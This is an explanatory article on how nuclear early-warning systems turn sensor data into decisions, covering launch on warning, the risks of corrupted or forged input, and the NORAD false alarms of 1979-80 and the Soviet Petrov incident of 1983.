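# Automated decisions on corrupted or manipulated data in nuclear early warning and military crises

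## How a warning system turns sensor data into a decision

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect a missile attack and report it to the people who decide on a response. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China is building one. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is all the people, equipment and procedures through which a state warns, orders and controls its nuclear forces. Computers have done much of the early-warning work for decades, because a missile's flight is too short for people to gather and compare the data by hand.

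A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed attack). Either error can start with corrupted input, which is data that are wrong for any reason, from a broken part to deliberate forgery. Conventional forces have the same problem, since their air-defence computers and decision-support systems also work on radar tracks that may be wrong. Decision-support systems sort data, assess a situation or recommend an action, but leave the decision to a person. The American nuclear warning system is a good example of how the parts fit together because nuclear warning has the shortest deadline and the highest stakes, and the American system has a long public record.

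### From the satellite to the president

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) examined the American system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described a chain that runs from sensors through computers and communication links to command posts. The equipment has changed much more since then than the sequence has.

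An infrared satellite detects the heat from a burning rocket motor's plume, and the system compares that signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so a detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will also pick up many events that are not launches. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between sensitivity and false detections "a continuing problem". Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect launches today, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the programme that will eventually replace them.

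The satellite relays its signal to a ground station. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, traced the next steps in the system of that time. A computer at the station interpreted and analysed the signal, passed the analysis to an operator and generated a message to the command posts, which checked that the station had sent it. Meanwhile, the sensors kept tracking the object and sent updates. A person watched the processed data at every step and could declare the alarm false.

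The message arrived at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command with its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. There, Marsh wrote, one centre called the sensor sites to confirm the report. Another checked whether the object was one of more than 4,000 already in space, a third reported solar activity, and a fourth added intelligence. NORAD's commander used this information to judge whether North America was under threat.

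By then the ground radars should also have produced data. Marsh's figures for this were two to five minutes after launch for a missile from a submarine near the coast, and up to ten minutes for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from Soviet territory. A radar tracks the object itself, whereas the satellite detects only its heat. The American system therefore requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. For example, a cloud that reflects sunlight into an infrared detector will not show up on radar as a climbing missile.

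When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts conferred, and in 1980 they had three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate what the sensors had picked up. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but none had ever taken place. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Of the four threat assessment conferences in that period, one was caused by a decaying rocket body in low orbit, one by a Soviet training launch, and two by errors in NORAD's own computers and communications. Those two false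 alarms later reshaped the system.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, an expert on American command and control, drew up a timetable of these steps for an attack with Russian ICBMs. The figures are his estimates, not official ones.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step, as estimated by Blair |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and transmits the data to the warning teams |
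| 4 | The teams report their first level of confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
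| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

On this timetable, the president hears the response options before the radars confirm anything, when the evidence comes from only one kind of sensor. The president then has about seven minutes to decide, or only two after confirmation if the radars are slow. This may explain why published figures differ so much. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts the time spent working out whether an attack is under way, and estimates two or three minutes at best.

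A submarine attack would leave too little time to follow the timetable. Marsh put the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at nine to twelve minutes. If Blair's sequence ran at the same speed, the first warhead would land at about the time the briefing began. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

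Other states may have even less time. Postol (2022) estimated that Russian leaders would get about seven to eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine attack, a third to a quarter of what American leaders have. According to a Pentagon report that Erickson (2025) summarises, China is now acquiring satellites that can detect an ICBM about 90 seconds after launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, with large ground radars to corroborate the alert.

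### Launch on warning

The deadline in Blair's timetable comes from launch on warning, the plan to fire nuclear weapons after sensors have detected an attack and before the first warhead lands. A state that wants to keep this option has to count backwards from impact. Blair allows five minutes for the salvo, about two for crews to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons, and about three to give, format and transmit the order. These steps take up about the last ten minutes of the half hour. Detection, first assessment and the call to the president take up nearly ten minutes at the start.

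The pressure on a president to decide quickly comes from the missiles in silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, compared the parts of the American force. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can fly away if warning comes early enough, but ICBMs sit in fixed silos whose locations the enemy knows. A president who expects to lose those missiles must use them within minutes or accept the loss. If the plan is instead to absorb the attack and answer from submarines, the president can wait and see whether anything lands.

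Better sensors made launch on warning workable. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System then gave about fifteen minutes' notice. The National Security Archive considers that enough for a rudimentary capability, which became more robust when warning satellites arrived in the early 1970s. Part of the time gained by earlier detection went into making a launch before impact possible instead of giving leaders longer to think.

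Critics of the option argue that it invites accidental war. In the Congressional Research Service's summary of their case, a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait, and would get better information by waiting. Defenders answer that a president doesn't have to use the option and would not treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out Russian attack. Chambers and colleagues add that the option helps deter an attack, because an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos is less likely to try. They also point out that several US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that every past false missile warning was discovered before it reached a presidential decision. They recommended keeping the option.

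The defenders' reply works better for weak alarms than for strong ones. Chambers and colleagues themselves say that the pressure to launch would be high only if the enemy seemed to be mounting a massive strike on American nuclear forces with a good chance of success. The dangerous false alarm is therefore one that clearly appears to show a massive attack, as the error of November 1979 did on NORAD's screens. Officers caught that error in time, as they caught the others, but a handful of successes is weak evidence that they will always do so, and a single miss could be catastrophic.

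### Four ways for data to be wrong

Corrupted input comes in several kinds, which call for different remedies. The four examples here are invented.

- **Faulty.** A damaged element in a satellite's infrared detector reads hot all the time, and the software reports a plume over empty steppe.
- **Incomplete.** A radar on the northern coast is down for repair. Its sector of the display is blank, and a blank sector looks the same as a quiet one.
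- **Out of date.** The catalogue of objects in orbit is a day old. A satellite has changed its orbit overnight, matches no entry, and appears on the screen as an unknown object on its way in.
- **Forged.** An intruder on the line between a ground station and a command post inserts a message, correct in every detail of format, that reports twelve launches.

Faults tend to produce nonsensical data, which an experienced officer can often recognise. Gaps and old data are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks odd. A forger who knows what the officer expects to see can make false data look plausible. Engineers use the term "adversarial input" for data deliberately corrupted to cause a wrong output. Spoofing is sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one.

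Most of the false indications in Hart and Goldwater's counts fit none of the four. The 3,703 routine conferences resulted from physical events that the sensors had detected, or from changes in the sensors' own set-up. NORAD estimated that computers and communication equipment generated false information only two or three times a year. Usually, the sensors had accurately measured something harmless, so even perfect data would leave open the question of what the heat came from.

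### Inform, recommend, act

The possible effects of a wrong input depend on how much the system does with it. A system that informs shows its operators a plume, a track or a count of missiles. A system that recommends also ranks the possible responses or names one. A system that acts carries out the response. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this supervised autonomy when someone is watching and can stop the system, and full autonomy when nobody is watching for some period.

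Hart and Goldwater described the American warning system as a source of information for human decisions. They wrote that the country depended on computers without being controlled by them, since trained people judged the data at every step and only those people could order a response. The risk of accidental war depends heavily on whether this is true. Marsh disputed a model by an analyst named Bereanu that treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one connected machine. In that model, a false alarm triggers an American launch, which triggers the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch, so any uncorrected false alarm ends in war. Marsh objected that the links are not automatic, because people stand between them and, in the United States, an entirely separate computer system controlled missile launches.

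A person in the decision chain is a safeguard only if that person can reject the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An explainer on missile warning, bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, argues that short warning times make checking almost impossible, so staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". Rules can have the same effect. Until the summer of 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of missile attack, which left little room for the officer's own judgment.

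Even a system that only informs people depends on earlier choices about what to show them. For example, someone set the heat level below which satellite detections never reach a screen.

Horowitz and colleagues write that automation can give leaders more time by processing information faster, and that it has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, but they worry about its brittleness. The older automated systems in nuclear operations follow if-then rules that experts wrote by hand. These rules work well in predictable settings but often work badly in new ones, and few settings would be as new as a nuclear attack.

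### The threshold for acting

Suppose a designer wants the machine to recommend or take the optimal action, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, given all the sensor data. Let C_F be the loss from acting on a false alarm and C_M the loss from missing a real attack, each measured relative to the right choice.

If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it waits, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is cheaper when

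p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad, it is 10/11, or about 91%.

Much of the quarrel over launch on warning fits into this formula. A force that can survive an attack makes waiting cheaper. C_M falls, the threshold rises, and the president can ask for stronger evidence. Chambers and colleagues recommend spending on survivability for essentially this reason. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to run the risks of automation, and those are the states with the largest C_M. The formula also explains why one alarm can justify some responses and not others. Starting the engines of the bombers costs little if the alarm is false. Suppose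 the loss of the bombers on the ground would be a thousand times worse: then a probability of 0.1% is enough, and Hart and Goldwater did defend that step as prudent. (It is less cheap if the other side can see it and draws conclusions of its own.)

To estimate p, the system has to start from a prior, the probability of attack before the alarm, and revise it by the strength of the evidence. For example, a hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack. An alarm is therefore 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900 times as likely when there is an attack as when there is none, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900.

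Suppose the peacetime prior is one in a million per period. The odds after an alarm are then 9,900 to a million, so p, the probability that the alarm is real, is about 1%. It is this low, even with such a good sensor, because false alarms far outnumber attacks. A million periods would include on average one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms.

If the prior probability of an attack in a given period is one in a thousand during a crisis, a million such periods would contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and still produce only about 100 false alarms, so p, the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack, is now about 91%.

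With the 9% threshold, which applies when a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system ignores the alarm in peacetime and acts on it in a crisis. The sensor, signal and software are the same in both cases, and only the prior probability of attack differs. Engineers can count false alarms, but no one can measure how many nuclear attacks occur per thousand crises. Designers therefore have to assume a prior, and the system's choice is optimal only under that assumption. If the true crisis figure were one in 100,000, the alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack, right at the threshold. A system built with a prior of one in 1,000 would calculate a high probability of attack and act on what was probably a false alarm.

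Human analysts also apply priors. Chambers and colleagues list, among the checks on false alarms, analysts who consider the international situation when judging whether a warning is accurate. This protects against error in quiet times but makes a false alarm more believable in a crisis. A forger can deliberately send a false alarm during a crisis, which makes the assumed false-alarm rate useless.

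### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology is meant to help with this weakness. If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, a second alarm multiplies the odds by another 9,900, raising the peacetime probability from 1% to about 99%. If the second sensor does not raise an alarm, the probability falls almost to zero.

A rule that requires both alarms catches 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of attacks, so missed attacks double from 1% to 2%. This fits Marsh's view that a warning policy cannot lower one kind of error without raising the other. The tradeoff is still very good, because false alarms drop from 1 in 10,000 periods to 1 in 100 million. If a period is an hour, that is one false alarm in about 11,000 years.

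A figure like that is suspect because it assumes the sensors are independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault or deception defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. If the two sensors share every fault, the second sounds whenever the first does and adds no information, so the peacetime probability stays at 1% however many alarms sound.

If 1% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that trips both, and the sensors are otherwise independent, two alarms in peacetime mean about a 49% chance of a real attack instead of 99%. If the shared portion is 10%, the chance is just under 9%, which is below the threshold for acting. A small overlap removes most of the second sensor's benefit because, when two good sensors both give a false alarm, the shared cause is nearly always the reason.

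Using different physics makes the sensors independent of one another, but not the equipment that processes their data. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts, one of which was NORAD. The other three also received the data through NORAD, so their officers could compare two separate computations. The radars that would confirm an attack by Soviet ICBMs sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts saw only what NORAD's computers sent on.

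## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Failures at two different points in NORAD's computer complex caused the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. In November, simulated attack data got into the computers that analysed sensor reports, and NORAD's displays showed a plausible Soviet attack. In June, a faulty chip changed the numbers in messages to other command posts, although the analysis was correct and NORAD's displays showed no attack.

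### 9 November 1979

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the November alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that a test scenario had appeared on NORAD's display as a mass missile raid. The computers automatically passed the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as designed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a real one, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

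Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) noticed that NORAD's picture did not match the data they received directly from the sensors. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. By Brown's account, the officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

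The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times: the test data were live for three minutes, and eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The two accounts may measure to different endpoints. According to a headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 briefing book, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". That conclusion contradicts both other accounts, most likely because the headline is missing the word "no".

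NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base with neither the president nor Brown on board. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes ICBM crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also says the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown's account is probably right, even though he had reason to be reassuring, because he did tell Carter when bomber crews started their engines the following June.

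### How the test data got in

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the 1979 false alarm happened while NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual story, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. Newspapers printed that story at the time, after Pentagon briefings.

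Nobody found out how it crossed. A review board modelled on those that investigate aircraft accidents spent four months on the question and ran its last test in February 1980. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, then reported to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the failure of the device involved, a Message Generator Recorder, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980). The wrong-tape story is therefore more definite than the board's findings.

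The accident was possible because NORAD was testing unfinished software on the computers it used to detect missiles. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but had not received the money. They got it after the alarm. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the price of an offsite test facility at $16 million. The facility duplicated the functions of the system in Cheyenne Mountain, so programmers could load it with simulated attacks without touching the live system.

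Brown had assured Carter in November that a recurrence was already impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed for real data twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, during trials of a new coastal radar, the radar's computer classified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, a switch in the wrong position caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as real. No forces reacted either time. A general was supervising each test, and for the second, all the users had 72 hours' notice and shared an open telephone line.

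An offsite facility would probably not have prevented either of these errors, since both happened at the sensor stations. Such a facility lets programmers work on the central software in isolation, but a test of the whole chain, from sensor to command post, has to run on the real chain. The forces were protected in March because the people at the receiving end knew a test was coming.

### How zeros became twos

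The June alarms originated in filler messages that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines to the other command posts were open. Hart and Goldwater found that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including the fields for the number of missiles launched, which normally contained zeros.

A small computer called a multiplexer assembled the messages after the main computers had analyzed the data. One of its integrated circuits failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200. In the codes that computers commonly use for digits, 0 and 2 differ by only one bit, so a small fault was enough to turn a line test into a report of an attack.

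NORAD couldn't see this happen because its own displays received their data by another route, and it had no screen that showed what was going out to the others. The first sign came on 28 May 1980, when SAC and the Pentagon's alternate command post displayed different numbers of missiles for about six seconds. No one took any action beyond starting a technical investigation.

The next alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, lasted much longer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the memorandum Brown wrote to Carter four days later, gives the sequence of events.

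| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 incoming missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200; its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 ICBMs that have all landed already; the officer calls a threat assessment conference |
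| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's staff had telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD saw no missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

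In November, only the first of these clues had been nearly as clear. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes displays that showed an unmistakable all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, and the same warning reached several posts. Someone had designed the simulated attack to look realistic. The June alarms came from a random fault, which is easier to catch than a good simulation, so they were a weaker test of the officers' judgment, even though they set more of the bomber force in motion.

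Alert measures also continued after doubts about the warning had arisen. The emergency command aircraft at Andrews taxied into position and stopped there. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference partly to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff when such a conference was called. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

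### The repeat on 6 June

NORAD staff then installed a software trap on 4 June to recognise the error if it came back, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980). The trap tested for a symptom, because the cause was still unknown. The fact sheet that Carter read the next day, which Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown, listed the cause as undetermined.

To find the source, NORAD put its computers back in the configuration of 3 June. The error returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June and reached the command posts before NORAD could catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds other posts' displays showed different totals. Bomber crews again started their engines. NORAD promptly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD had been looking for the fault on a system that was still connected to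 the command posts, which repeated the basic mistake of November 1979 in another form.

Afterwards NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Engineers at Ford Aerospace identified a particular chip as the cause, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. The evidence against the chip was good but incomplete. An attempt to reproduce the error succeeded on 6 June, but the National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed. In July, Brown reported to Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

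The lasting corrections dealt with the messages:

- NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. The new filler messages reported only the state of the communications and had no field for missiles.
- New programs traced each message through its preparation and checked that what went out matched what had come in.
- A new display let NORAD's staff see what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded whenever a message with missile numbers left the building.
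- SAC's duty officer was now, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect transmission errors. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number under special rules, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and a different remainder means that something changed in transmission. However, if a faulty chip inserts 2s before the sender calculates the remainder, the remainder will match the false message and the check will not detect the error. NORAD therefore also needed to compare the outgoing message with the original analysis. The change of format may have mattered most, because the new messages had no field for missile numbers where a wrong digit could appear.

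### What the investigators found

Senators Hart and Goldwater agreed with the GAO on the technical causes of the false alarms but disagreed about much of the background. The senators blamed the system's obsolescence on slow purchasing. The Air Force had conceived the 427M in 1968 and brought it on line in 1979, under the same purchasing rules as payroll computers. The senators wanted to exempt missile warning from those rules. The GAO could find no document linking the rules to the false alarms or the delays. It attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, and the delays to divided management and a higher-level order that NORAD use standard military computers. Those computers were not designed for real-time work, and NORAD was spending nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, on adapting them.

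Management of the warning system was fragmented. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the 427M, which had grown to 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions. Only one of the offices was at NORAD. In operation, SAC managed the sensors, another command ran the communications, and NORAD interpreted the results. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that this fragmentation caused the June alarms, but they recommended putting the resources under one commander. They also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it.

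Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures were to blame for the false alarms. He put the repairs at more than $16 million, a sum that covered the test facility prompted by the November alarm. His more worrying point was that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically, so the same input could produce different assessments. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved about half the differences. Disagreement between displays had helped expose the June error, but it is a less useful sign of a fault if displays can also disagree when nothing is broken.

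Hart and Goldwater's conference totals, broken down by year, show a growing load on the duty officers. Routine missile display conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Conferences about a possible threat to North America became nearly twice as frequent, with 78 in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980.

The senators counted four threat assessment conferences, and the GAO added a fifth on 6 June. The senators' count is better supported, because Brown mentioned only a display conference that day, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, also placed the incident below a threat assessment. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) described an earlier threat assessment conference, in June 1978, which lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in a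 radar system.

### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later Secretary of Defense. In the passage the National Security Archive quotes, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and in 2012 the Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979.

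Some evidence conflicts with that date. The NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reproduces a press report from the next day that put the alarm in the morning and cited officials who said the alarm was not urgent enough to notify top leaders. The Archive once suspected those officials of hiding the call to Brzezinski, but his covering note to Carter about Brown's explanation contains no hint of a night call either.

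The early hours of 3 June 1980 fit the story better. That alarm began shortly before three, and SAC's count rose from 200 to 2,020, close to the story's figures. The Archive's 2020 briefing book quotes Odom on the Pentagon's conference that night: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". Kimball gives 3 June as the date. Brzezinski apparently remembered a different date. WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* reports that he named 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview, a date that matches no known alarm.

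Odom had also taken a real call himself at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon told him that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's recollection years later, and his account may combine details from several nights. If the call to Brzezinski happened roughly as Gates described it, 3 June is the most likely date. The claim that Brzezinski was one minute from waking the president rests on memory alone.

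### Whether the checks would hold in a crisis

Brown thought the November alarm had vindicated the system, because people had caught the error before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached the same verdict on June, concluding that the electronics had failed, the people had judged correctly, and the country had been nowhere near nuclear war. Much of the evidence supports this view. On both occasions, satellites and radars unaffected by the faults gave officers strong evidence within minutes that the alarm was false. Many more decisions would have been needed to get from starting bomber engines to ordering an attack, and neither alarm got as far as a missile attack conference.

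By June, however, the repeated failures had weakened Brown's confidence in the computers, and he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that officers used to false alarms might ignore a real one. The command posts had recognised the bad data quickly but seemed confused while they looked for its source, and Hart and Goldwater were not sure the posts could have handled a real attack during that time.

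The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the outcome depended partly on luck. Soviet missile tests might have coincided with a false alarm, or a serious confrontation might have made officers quicker to launch the bombers. The first possibility was not remote. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers would have had to reconcile four detected launches with a display of 2,000. They could probably have done so, but not as quickly as when the sensors detected no launches.

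People also did not always follow the rules that were supposed to make them reliable. During the Oregon alarm, one radar out of three reported a launch with high confidence. According to Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called a higher conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. His judgment was good, but in a week of crisis he might well have called the conference.

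Political tension could also affect how the Soviet Union responded to a false alarm. After newspapers reported the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Relations were tense by then because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, but neither government was expecting an imminent attack.

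In a crisis, the lack of missile detections by the sensors would have been equally good evidence of a false alarm, but tension would have affected how long people were willing to rely on it and how much they had already set in motion. Quick telephone calls helped, and afterwards the command posts kept a voice line open at all times, but people on a call can only report what they can see. In June 1980, Odom drew a more radical conclusion in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*. He wanted an outside commission to investigate NORAD, as well as forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could give him.

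## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Officers could check NORAD's false alarms against good sensor data because the faults were in the computers that processed it. In the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, the error began at the sensor. A satellite detected what was probably sunlight on clouds, and computers on the ground reported it as missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no second sensor that could confirm or rule out the launches in time.

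### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

The Soviet Union named its first warning satellites Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Each carried an infrared telescope that could detect a burning rocket motor against space, but not against the surface of the Earth. The satellite therefore had to view the American missile fields almost edge-on, so that a climbing missile would soon appear above the edge of the Earth. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculated that the satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the point where a Minuteman missile's motor burns out.

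The satellites had this view because they flew long, narrow orbits, which ran from about 600 km to 39,700 km above the Earth and took just under twelve hours. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so each one could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, and four could cover the whole day. The full design had nine, so that several would usually be watching at once and sunlight or bright cloud was less likely to blind them all. Judging by Podvig's list of launches and failures, seven were working in September 1983.

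Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the viewing angle itself protected against false signals, because space contains few things that look like a missile plume. They also believe that the sensors had filters for narrow infrared bands in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, the main products of a rocket's exhaust, radiate strongly. In cold air, the same gases absorb sunlight in those bands. A line of sight that skims the Earth passes through a lot of air, so sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud should mostly be absorbed before it reaches the satellite. The air also hides the missile until it has climbed at least 10 km, so the designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to get fewer false alarms.

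Western analysts usually attribute the design to poor Soviet sensors, which could not look straight down as American ones did. Podvig thinks that was only part of the reason. A satellite fixed above the equator with a view down on the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory, and the early satellites failed too quickly to justify the more expensive launch to that orbit.

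### What went wrong on 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were then in line. Near the autumn equinox, sunlight could reflect off high cloud towards the satellite as if off a mirror, instead of scattering. High cloud also lies above most of the air that would absorb the light. The grazing view, meant to suppress sunlight, instead made the reflection far brighter.

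This is a reconstruction, and it presents the clouds over Malmstrom as a guess. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the alignment may have been the first since the system became operational the year before. Podvig blames the software, which could not handle reflections properly. The two explanations are compatible, since the optics let the light in and the software then had to tell it from a plume. According to Forden and colleagues, American satellites had an extra test, which compared each bright spot with the same patch of ground ten seconds earlier and later, because a missile would usually have moved and a cloud would not.

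Petrov's bunker, Serpukhov-15, validated satellite warnings before they went to the main warning centre. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reproduces part of his interview with the *Washington Post*, in which he described the computer reporting a launch from an American base and a red panel flashing the word "Start". The computer then reported four more launches. Petrov later said that the warning had passed some thirty layers of verification suspiciously fast. If those layers all examined the same satellite's signal, passing thirty of them was little stronger evidence of an attack than passing one.

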